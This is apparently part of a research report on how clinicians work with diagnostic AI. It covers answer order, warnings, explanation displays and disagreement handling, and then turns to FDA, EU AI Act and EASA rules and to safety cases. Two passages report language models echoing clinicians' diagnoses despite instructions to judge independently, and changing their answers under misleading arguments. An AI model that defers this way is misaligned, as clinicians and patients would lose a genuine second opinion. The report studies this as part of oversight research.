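After choosing a model and a type of explanation, a hospital must decide whether the clinician or the model answers first, how much explanation appears by default, whether clinicians can question the model, and what they do when they disagree with it. These arrangements are easier to change than the model, but each takes some of the clinicians' time or attention.

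### Who answers first

A clinician who answers before seeing the model's advice can compare it with her own opinion, but she has to work out every case herself. In Xu and colleagues' skin-image study, whether the answer or the advice came first made almost no difference to final accuracy.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial of 70 American physicians, who worked on written cases with a customised GPT-4. One group consulted the model from the start. The other group answered with ordinary resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. The model produced its own assessment and listed where it agreed and disagreed with theirs, and the physicians could then revise their answers.

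Physicians scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion, 82% after seeing it second and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI-first group took 631 seconds per case and the AI-second group took 688, but this difference was not significant.

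These results count against a rule that clinicians should always answer first. However, the model alone scored at least as well as either group, so anything that moved physicians towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The trial did not report how the two orders compared when the model was wrong, which is when answering first is supposed to help.

The AI-second arrangement was also flawed because the model received the physician's answers before giving its own and tended to repeat them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not. A physician could therefore mistake a repetition of her own answers for a second opinion.

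Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's list of diagnoses affects a model's list, using simulations with 61 published cases and 21 model configurations. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. The software can prevent this without extra work for the clinician by running the model on the patient's record alone and storing its answer before receiving the clinician's.

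Having clinicians answer before they see the model's suggestion works only if they make a real attempt. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 53 clinicians gave up to three diagnoses for difficult kidney cases, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The correct diagnosis was among their answers 25.4% of the time before the suggestion and 57.5% afterwards. But a control group of 44 clinicians without AI scored 37.2%. The AI group may have started lower because of chance or small differences between the groups, but people may also try less hard when they know that help is coming. Comparing the AI group's final score with the control group's therefore gives a fairer estimate of the benefit, about 20 percentage points, than the 32-point rise within the AI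 group.

Clinicians in that trial corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right one, and only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. The second figure probably understates how often bad suggestions misled clinicians, because the 69 appear to include every correct first answer, even those that matched GPT-5's. Completion time did not differ significantly between the groups.

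### Making people think before they accept advice

Asking for an answer first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes a person reason about the decision instead of quickly accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative diagnosis serve the same purpose. With an AI, the step might be a delay before the advice appears or a question about why the advice could be wrong.

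In the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews, such steps reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do when people make single, separate decisions. But in an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. The methods did especially badly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who might seem to need them most.

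The versions that reduce over-reliance most also tend to frustrate people most. Suppose a clinician reads 40 cases a day and each forced question takes 15 seconds. Answering one for every case takes ten minutes, and by the thirtieth case she may be typing anything just to close the window. If the question appears only when she disagrees with the model, and she disagrees in five of the 40 cases, answering takes just over a minute. The choice of question also matters. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a language model's answer help them spot flawed claims.

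### Warnings about errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings, which take only a few seconds to read. In three experiments, students and online volunteers played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of the same kind. They then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

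In the first experiment, some people were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
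| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy. This takes no extra work, but the evidence for it is thin because the difference between the two wordings was not significant. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, it made no significant difference while the AI was on. People who had both the warning and the AI made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone.

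People can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong. In the first experiment, people who had received no information estimated afterwards that 22% of the advice was wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they had followed the bad advice most often. A warning that named the unreliable kind of sample might have worked better, though the experiments did not test one. Hospitals could base such warnings on the pre-release audit, for example by telling radiologists that a model often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube. The experimental task was so easy that people could see for themselves when the AI was wrong, which clinicians often can't.

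### How much explanation to show

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. The clinicians wanted explanations most for complex or unfamiliar problems and when a tool was new to them. They expected to need explanations less as they gained experience and saw that the predictions were reliable. Half asked for explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to see how certain the model was.

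These are opinions about a future system. None of the 14 participants had used AI-driven decision support at work, so the interviews cannot show that the need for explanations falls with use. All the example predictions were correct, which may be why participants were not very troubled when two explanation methods gave different reasons. Even so, a display that lets experienced users skip the explanation would save them time.

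A hospital also has to choose between a fixed explanation and one that clinicians can explore. *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested both on 17 clinicians who assessed patients' risk of sepsis. The fixed screen listed the most important features with a short clinical interpretation. The exploratory screen let clinicians examine the model interactively in several ways. Each clinician saw three cases per screen, and the model was wrong about one of the three.

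Average accuracy was 72.5% with the fixed screen and 74.5% with the exploratory one, a difference well within chance (95% interval −15.7 to 17.6 points). Clinicians found the fixed screen easier, quicker and less demanding to use. They also rejected the wrong prediction more often with the fixed screen (65% compared with 47%).

That gap came entirely from the clinicians without intensive-care experience. They rejected the wrong prediction 50% of the time with the fixed screen and 20% with the exploratory one, while those with intensive-care experience rejected it 86% of the time with either. The percentages imply groups of ten and seven people, so the drop amounts to three clinicians, each of whom judged one wrong prediction per screen. The researchers did not test whether the drop was statistically significant. It is a reason to test exploratory screens with junior staff before introducing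 them, but too little evidence to establish that such screens make junior staff's decisions worse.

AICare, which several Chinese hospitals helped develop, predicts the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis, or of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. Clinicians can explore a prediction by following the risk as a curve over successive visits, opening the history of any factor behind it, reading a language model's summary and comparing the patient with others.

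*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare with 16 participants, 13 from kidney departments and three from obstetrics, including nurses and medical students. Each assessed ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the record, and the order varied. The researchers measured time, accuracy, workload, confidence, trust and ease of use, and counted from screen recordings how often participants inspected the evidence.

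Workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 on a 100-point scale, and confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Both changes were significant. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the researchers could compare it for only eight people, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

Senior clinicians tended to test the system's predictions, while juniors used the display to organise their own analysis. Seniors inspected points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved between past trends and current results four times as often. One chief physician distrusted the model because it gave weight to a blood marker that she thought unimportant in that context. A resident said he would look at the risk curve first to judge the patient's overall risk.

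With AICare, seniors slowed from 114 to 132 seconds per case and juniors sped up from 111 to 75, although neither change was significant. Zhu and colleagues call the juniors' approach "cognitive scaffolding" but acknowledge that it could turn into passive acceptance. The five seniors went from 14 correct answers out of 25 to 20, and the three juniors from 11 out of 15 to 9, but these figures don't show whether the juniors were using AICare as scaffolding or passively accepting its output. The study also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, because the static summary used for comparison had neither.

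The two studies are reasonably consistent. Interactive tools help clinicians who know what to look for, but may only make others more confident. A sensible default is a short fixed explanation with the model's certainty and known weaknesses, plus interactive tools one click away. Participants in the sepsis study suggested a similar hybrid.

### Questioning the model

The clinician can also argue with a language model. A conversation might expose a weak reason that the clinician would miss in a fixed explanation, but it takes time, and the model may change its answer without good reason.

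Trials of open-ended access to a model have had mixed results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked with or without GPT-4. Scores were only two points higher with the model (95% interval −4 to 8). In a second trial, 92 physicians made decisions about managing patients, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* analysed chat logs from two trials and found that physicians who pasted in the whole case did no better than those who summarised it or asked short questions.

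Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the diagnostic trial and found a clear benefit. Their system compared the two sets of answers and criticised both before allowing further discussion, which may explain the difference, although their physicians also had more experience with such models. Further questioning was optional, and 14 of the 43 physicians in the AI-second group asked nothing more, yet all 14 changed at least one answer after reading the model's response. The kidney specialists also gained about 20 points from a fixed suggestion that they could not question.

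None of these trials randomized whether physicians could question the model, so they do not show that questioning helped. The structured comparison has better support. Outside medicine, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a conversational explanation system with a dashboard among 306 people deciding on loans. Conversation improved their understanding only slightly, and they relied on the AI too much.

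In another arrangement, the physician receives the model's advice while questioning the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study in which 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. The correct diagnosis was among the three the doctor gave 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

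The assistant also ran out of doctors' sight in the other consultations, which gave the researchers a baseline for over-reliance. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. So much of the apparent deference was error that would have happened anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance, but a difference of that size would matter in a clinic.

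How the clinician phrases a challenge may affect the answer. In simulated disagreements, Lopez and colleagues found that some models readily changed their answers and others rarely did, but misleading arguments could change the answers of even the generally resistant ones. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to misleading input. Asking "Which findings count against this diagnosis?" is therefore safer than asking "Isn't this more likely to be gout?" If the model changes its answer without citing a new finding, its agreement is very weak evidence that the clinician is right.

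### When clinician and model disagree

If a hospital let the clinician's answer stand whenever the clinician and the model disagreed, it could lose some of the accuracy gained by consulting the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answers with their sources. The physicians rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

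In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the model's was right, but not both. The model was right in 171 of these and the physician in 48. Physicians would therefore have got 171 of these decisions wrong by always keeping their first answer, and 48 wrong by always adopting the model's.

Checking the sources did not reliably help physicians tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. When the model was right, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% if they did not. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. Some may have rated a source as supportive because they had already accepted the model's answer. Still, clinicians need to check not only whether a source supports the advice, but also whether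 the source applies to this patient and rules out their own diagnosis.

None of these trials tested whether calling a second clinician is a good way to settle a disagreement between physician and model. A rough calculation suggests that following the majority would work badly. Suppose a colleague who has seen neither answer beforehand has to choose between the two, and is right 70% of the time. With the proportions above, she would side with the first physician in about 39% of the disagreements, and the model would still be right in 60% of those. These figures apply only to that model and those questions, and assume the colleague's errors are independent of the first physician's. A second clinician is more useful if she can bring new evidence, for instance by examining the patient or ordering a test.

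Hospitals could also avoid some disagreements by dividing up the cases. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance brought no average improvement because the radiologists gave it too little weight, and uncertain AI advice did harm. His proposal saves the most time, but it depends on the model's confidence being justified. A model that has learned a shortcut can be very confident in cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and no clinician would review those cases.

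### One case from start to finish

The following protocol combines the better-supported choices. The patient and the figures are invented, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

A man has had a chest tube for three days to treat a collapsed lung, and his doctors want to remove it. The hospital's model has run on his latest X-ray and stored the result. The radiologist reads the image and enters "lung fully expanded, fairly sure". The screen shows the model's result only after this entry. It gives an 88% probability of a collapsed lung, with a warning that one in ten such alarms in patients with chest tubes was wrong in testing.

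If the clinician and the model had agreed, the case would have ended once she entered her answer, which took a few seconds. Because they disagree, the screen displays a heatmap and a prompt to write what she would expect to see if the model were right. She writes that the edge of the lung should be visible, with no blood vessels beyond it. She enlarges the image and finds no such edge. The heatmap highlights the tube, which is a reason to discount the prediction but does not show that the lung has expanded.

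The hospital requires a clinician to call a second person when a mistake could cause serious harm and she can't settle the question from the evidence she has. Removing the tube too early could be dangerous, so she calls a colleague, who reads the X-ray before seeing her answer or the model's. He is unsure, so they order an ultrasound. It shows no air around the lung, and they remove the tube. The next day's X-ray is normal.

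The software stores most of the record automatically, and the radiologist adds only the reason for her decision.

| What is recorded | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Image, model version, prediction and explanation | Reproduce the case |
| First answer, confidence and time taken | See whether the advice changed her mind, and what it cost |
| Final decision, with a reason from a short list ("relied on chest tube") | Group similar disagreements |
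| Second reader's answer, given independently | See whether the case was hard for people too |
| Later test results and outcome | Find out who was right |

Individual clinicians have difficulty noticing a pattern in a model's errors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, and each physician sees only a few relevant cases. This radiologist might meet three such alarms in a month and overrule one. The whole hospital might have 40, and later tests might show that 12 were wrong. If the true error rate were one in ten, as found when the model was tested, 12 or more errors would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such months.

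The hospital should decide in advance what number triggers a report, and should send the developer all 40 cases, since the 12 errors are hard to interpret without the total. The developer can then test whether the tube is causing the errors before revising the model. The hospital should also follow up a random sample of cases where the clinician and model agreed, because a mistake they both make never appears as a disagreement.

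## What medical and aviation rules ask for

The hospital in the chest-tube example chose its own procedure, but regulators decide what a developer must show before a hospital or airline can use a model. Laws and regulations are binding, while guidance describes how a regulator interprets the law, and a company may comply in another way. In aviation, much of the newest material is still in draft.

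The texts also require different things of explanations. A rule can require that an explanation exists, that a person can understand it, or that people make better decisions with it. A developer can meet the first two requirements and fail the third, as in the breast-imaging experiment, where more detailed displays lowered accuracy.

### When American law relies on the clinician's check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

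1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

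These conditions are binding. The FDA interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), this guidance makes a small correction to the 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance.

Because of the ban on images and signals, most of the systems in this report are devices however good their explanations are. They include melanoma classifiers, chest X-ray models and Prescience, which uses sensor data during anaesthesia. Explanations can change the legal status only of software that works from information such as diagnoses, single test results or a radiologist's written report. One blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern.

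The software must also leave the decision to the clinician. It may list treatment options, even in order of priority, but it may not give a specific directive. The FDA makes an exception where only one option is clinically appropriate, and does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

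To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe four things in plain language:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the information the software needs, and its required quality;
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, including any that are missing or unexpected.

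The most useful information should come first, to avoid overloading the clinician.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check anything. The FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias, its term for over-relying on an automated suggestion. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this. The argument is plausible, but having time is not enough to keep clinicians from being misled. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, biased predictions misled clinicians who were answering a survey, with no patient waiting.

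### A kidney tool and a mammogram tool

Two of the FDA's examples show which software counts as a device. The first tool, which is not a device, helps doctors choose a treatment for end-stage kidney disease. Suppose a doctor opens it for a patient who is about to need dialysis. It reads her diagnosis, test results and age from her record and lists the options that practice guidelines support. Beside each option, it shows which facts about her matched which criterion in the guideline, and it warns that one expected test result is missing. The doctor can open the guideline, compare it with the record and order the missing test.

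The second tool suggests follow-up after an annual mammogram. It reads the patient's record and the findings in her latest mammogram report, not the mammogram itself. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and clearly states its purpose and its intended users and patients. The decision isn't urgent, but the FDA still classes the tool as a device because the clinician can't review the basis of its advice.

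| What the clinician can see | Kidney tool | Mammogram tool |
|---|---|---|
| Facts taken from the record | Listed, with gaps marked | Not adequately disclosed |
| Source of the recommendations | Named guidelines and the studies behind them | A large dataset, without details of its patients or of whether the test data were independent |
| Reason for advising this patient | Her facts set against the guideline's criteria | No information on the key variables |

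The kidney tool's explanation is close to what Fok and Weld mean by verifiable. The doctor can confirm that the patient meets a criterion, and if the guideline is sound, the recommendation follows.

The mammogram tool fails only on disclosure, so its developer could apparently get it to pass by disclosing more. Suppose the next version describes the dataset fully and prints "dense breast tissue, previous biopsy, mother had breast cancer" beside its advice to consider an extra scan. The clinician can check all three facts in the record, but she can't work out whether they justify the scan, because that depends on weights the model learned from 100,000 cases. The guidance also doesn't set a faithfulness test, so the printed factors might not be the ones that produced the advice.

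A tool that monitors patients' records for sepsis and raises an alarm is regulated regardless of what it displays, because it supports an urgent decision and gives a specific diagnostic output.

Software that meets all four conditions escapes FDA oversight as a device, so the clinician's check replaces the regulator's. The guidance says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", though one might expect them to show that clinicians can carry out this check. The statute concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a developer can satisfy it even if busy clinicians never open the guideline.

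### Testing readers with the device

Federal regulations are stricter for some software that counts as a medical device. The regulation on medical image analysers, 21 CFR 892.2070, covers programs that mark possible abnormalities on radiology images, such as lung nodules. Developers must submit test results showing that the device improves the performance of the people reading the images when they use it as instructed.

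However, it compares reading with the device to reading without it, and does not measure the effect of the explanation separately. A product could therefore pass because its predictions are good, even if its explanations made readers less accurate.

In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, a set of non-binding principles for machine-learning devices in general. The principles recommend judging the performance of the clinician and the model together, rather than the model alone. A companion document from 2024 recommends telling users about a device's performance, its limitations and, where possible, how it reaches its output.

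On 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew a 2017 guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still lists a document of that title among existing policies, but links to the version published by an international forum of regulators. The withdrawal does not change binding requirements, such as the one for image analysers, but it leaves developers with less official advice on validating other software.

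### What the EU's AI Act adds

European law has no comparable exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. The Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The kidney tool would probably need this assessment. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies medical devices that contain AI and need such an assessment as high-risk systems.

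Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Read literally, this does not oblige every developer to supply a heatmap or a list of weighted factors. Explaining clearly what an 88% probability means and when the model tends to be wrong might satisfy the article better than an attribution nobody can interpret.

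Article 14 deals with human oversight. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Another article obliges the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

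These duties concern what the overseer is able to do, but they do not set a rate at which she must catch errors or require a trial to measure how often she does. A developer might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a general warning, but such warnings had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Article 14 requires a second check for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, but not for diagnosis. Two people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it.

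Under Article 86, a person has the right to ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it based on a high-risk AI system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

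The right applies only to uses listed in the Act's third annex. In medicine, these include systems that prioritise emergency patients but not diagnostic software in general. A patient left waiting in an emergency department because of a triage score could therefore ask for an explanation, but a patient whose melanoma a classifier missed generally could not under this article. The hospital has to explain its decision, not the model's calculations. It could say that the system gave the patient a low priority and that a nurse reviewed the score, and list the symptoms the nurse considered.

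Developers of medical devices can combine the Act's paperwork with what they already prepare under the Medical Device Regulation, and the notified body assesses both together. The regulation, which is already binding, requires developers to provide clinical evidence that a device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and to reduce the risk of errors in use. Like the American rule on image analysers, it applies to the whole device, so a developer need not show that the explanation contributes anything.

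Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because member states were late in designating authorities and technical standards were missing. The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reported that month, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the third annex, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The right in Article 86 also depends on the high-risk category, so its practical force before December 2027 is uncertain.

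### Aviation's three audiences

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not apply directly to aircraft systems. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take the Act's requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting those rules. In the meantime, developers can use the guidance in the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first set, not as definitive ways to comply.

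The concept paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The suitable detail and timing depend on the audience. Suppose an airliner has to divert because a passenger is seriously ill, and an AI assistant recommends an airport 20 minutes farther than the nearest one.

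| Audience | What they need to know | In the diversion example |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and certification authorities, before use | Whether the model has errors, bias or unintended behaviour | Whether it favours airports where the airline has a base, because past crews often diverted there |
| Pilots, during the flight | Whether the recommendation is appropriate now | The nearest runway has too strong a crosswind, according to a report ten minutes old |
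| Investigators and safety staff, afterwards | What the system received and did, and how the crew interacted with it | The weather feed had stopped updating an hour earlier |

EASA treats the needs of engineers and investigators together because both want details of the system's inner workings that a pilot could not use in flight. For engineers, it says developers should choose explanation methods that strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias and help to rule out unintended behaviour. It gives heatmaps as an example for image networks. EASA treats explanation as secondary to learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the training process. It considers explainability impractical without confidence in the model's performance.

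To help investigators, the rules mainly require a record. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was built for and whether its confidence is high enough, and record the results. After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when communication between crew and system broke down. Airborne systems need a memory that survives a crash. This record resembles the hospital record in the chest-tube example, but EASA specifies it in much more detail.

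An explanation for pilots should let them judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. This is closer to Fok and Weld's criterion than anything in the AI Act. The explanation might include the system's goal, the circumstances it considered, the weight of each factor and the source of its data. Pilots should be able to ask for more detail, and the amount shown should depend on their expertise, the task and the time available.

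Whether a system needs such explanations depends on its role. EASA sees no need for new explanation features in a display that only improves detection of nearby traffic, because existing cockpit design rules cover it. Such features become necessary when the system recommends a choice, as the diversion assistant does, and remain necessary when it acts under the pilot's oversight. A fully autonomous flight would have no pilot to receive explanations.

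Two parts of this guidance are weak. One objective is for developers to ensure that each explanation is valid, which presumably includes faithfulness, but unlike many of the other objectives, it comes with no suggested way to show compliance. The paper also suggests that pilots who trust the system may accept less detail, while those who distrust it may want more. A pilot who trusts a faulty system too much could then get the least information to correct that trust. EASA does recognise that a good explanation can lower trust, for example by warning of a malfunction.

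EASA also limits where developers can use machine learning, even with good explanations. Aviation components are graded from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where failure has no effect on safety. The agency says it will initially restrict models trained on labelled data to level C or below, and those trained on unlabelled data to level D.

For some systems, exhaustive checking can provide assurance that an explanation could not. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied small neural networks that compress a huge table of collision-avoidance advice to fit on aircraft computers. They compared the network's answer with the table at every point on a grid of possible encounters. The network was right for at least 97% of the data, and a small lookup table supplied the correct answer for the rest. Nobody has to interpret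 the network to know that the combined system matches the original table at those points. But the method requires a complete table of correct answers, which doesn't exist for chest X-rays.

### What is still in draft

EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says it proposes detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. These specifications are not yet binding. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's account of its work for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) mentions only the first. The task is large, since EASA's terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, air traffic management and aerodromes among those it intends to amend.

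The third issue of the concept paper is also a draft. EASA published it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

A joint working group of SAE, an American-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing an industry standard for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation. SAE calls it AS6983 (earlier ARP6983), and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming in August 2026. Once published, the standard would give developers an agreed process to follow, but it would not be law by itself. Regulators would have to accept it as a way of meeting their rules.

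### Existence, understanding or better decisions

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must an explanation exist? | Must a person be able to understand it? | Must the developer prove that people decide better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Binding statute, non-binding FDA guidance | Yes, the basis of each recommendation | Yes, well enough to review it independently | No, though some tools may need usability testing |
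| US regulation on image analysers | Binding | No | Users need clear instructions | Yes, for the whole device |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | No | Users need clear instructions | Clinical evidence for the whole device, but not always a comparison of decisions |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, but for medical devices the duties start in August 2028 | Information for interpreting the output, with explanation features "where applicable" | Yes | No |
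| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance | Yes, once the system recommends or acts | Yes, and use it to judge the output | Not among its objectives for explanations |

None of these rules requires proof that an explanation improves decisions more than the prediction alone does. That is reasonable where the regulator tests the whole product with its users, because the combined result affects patients. The developer then has a commercial reason to remove a harmful explanation, but no duty to check whether an explanation is harmful.

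The American exemption is harder to defend, because the explanation is part of the reason for not testing the product. EASA treats software tools in aviation organisations more strictly. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The FDA's exemption requires the software to make a review of its reasoning possible, but doesn't require the review to take place.

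The regulators also respond differently to lack of time. The FDA treats an urgent decision as ruling out independent review, so the software remains a device. EASA accepts in its concept paper that a pilot may have no use for an explanation in a time-critical situation. She can learn beforehand how the system behaves and receive the explanation afterwards, but neither lets her check the output when she has to act on it. Safety in that situation depends on the system's tested performance, and EASA's limits on critical components matter more than its objectives for explanations.

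## Using expert review as evidence in a safety case

In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers often write a safety case before putting a system into service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) explains that NHS standards require one for health software too. A developer who has audited a model, corrected it and tested it with clinicians must state in the safety case what each of those results proves.

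In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) break a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model does not rely on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs". The evidence might be the model's predictions for 300 X-rays before and after an editor erased the tube. The argument connecting the two is that if the model relied on the tube, its predicted probability of a collapsed lung would fall once the tube was gone.

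Writing the argument down lets critics challenge specific steps. For instance, they might object that the editing left a smudge that the model still treats as a tube. A radiologist who checks the edited images for smudges provides evidence for one step of the argument. If she only reports that the model's heatmaps look sensible, it is much harder to tell which claim her opinion supports.

### A pattern for interpretability

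Safety engineers often reuse the structure of an argument, and they call the reusable version a pattern. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, published one whose top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer supports it with three further claims:

- The method is right. It gives the kind of information people need and is faithful enough to the model.
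- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right, so those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the other recommends a diagnosis and referral from the map alone. Retinal specialists work in a similar order, so they can check the map against the scan for errors. The map is a faithful account of this part of the process because the diagnosis is based only on it. However, specialists can't follow the computation inside either network, so a specialist who agrees with the map still can't see how the system got from the map to the diagnosis.

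Ward and Habli's pattern supports a claim about interpretability, and the rest of the safety case has to show how interpretability reduces harm. They also warn that even explanations that closely match a model can mislead. For example, several quite different explanations may fit the model equally well, and a small change in the input may alter them.

### A ventilator model from claim to evidence

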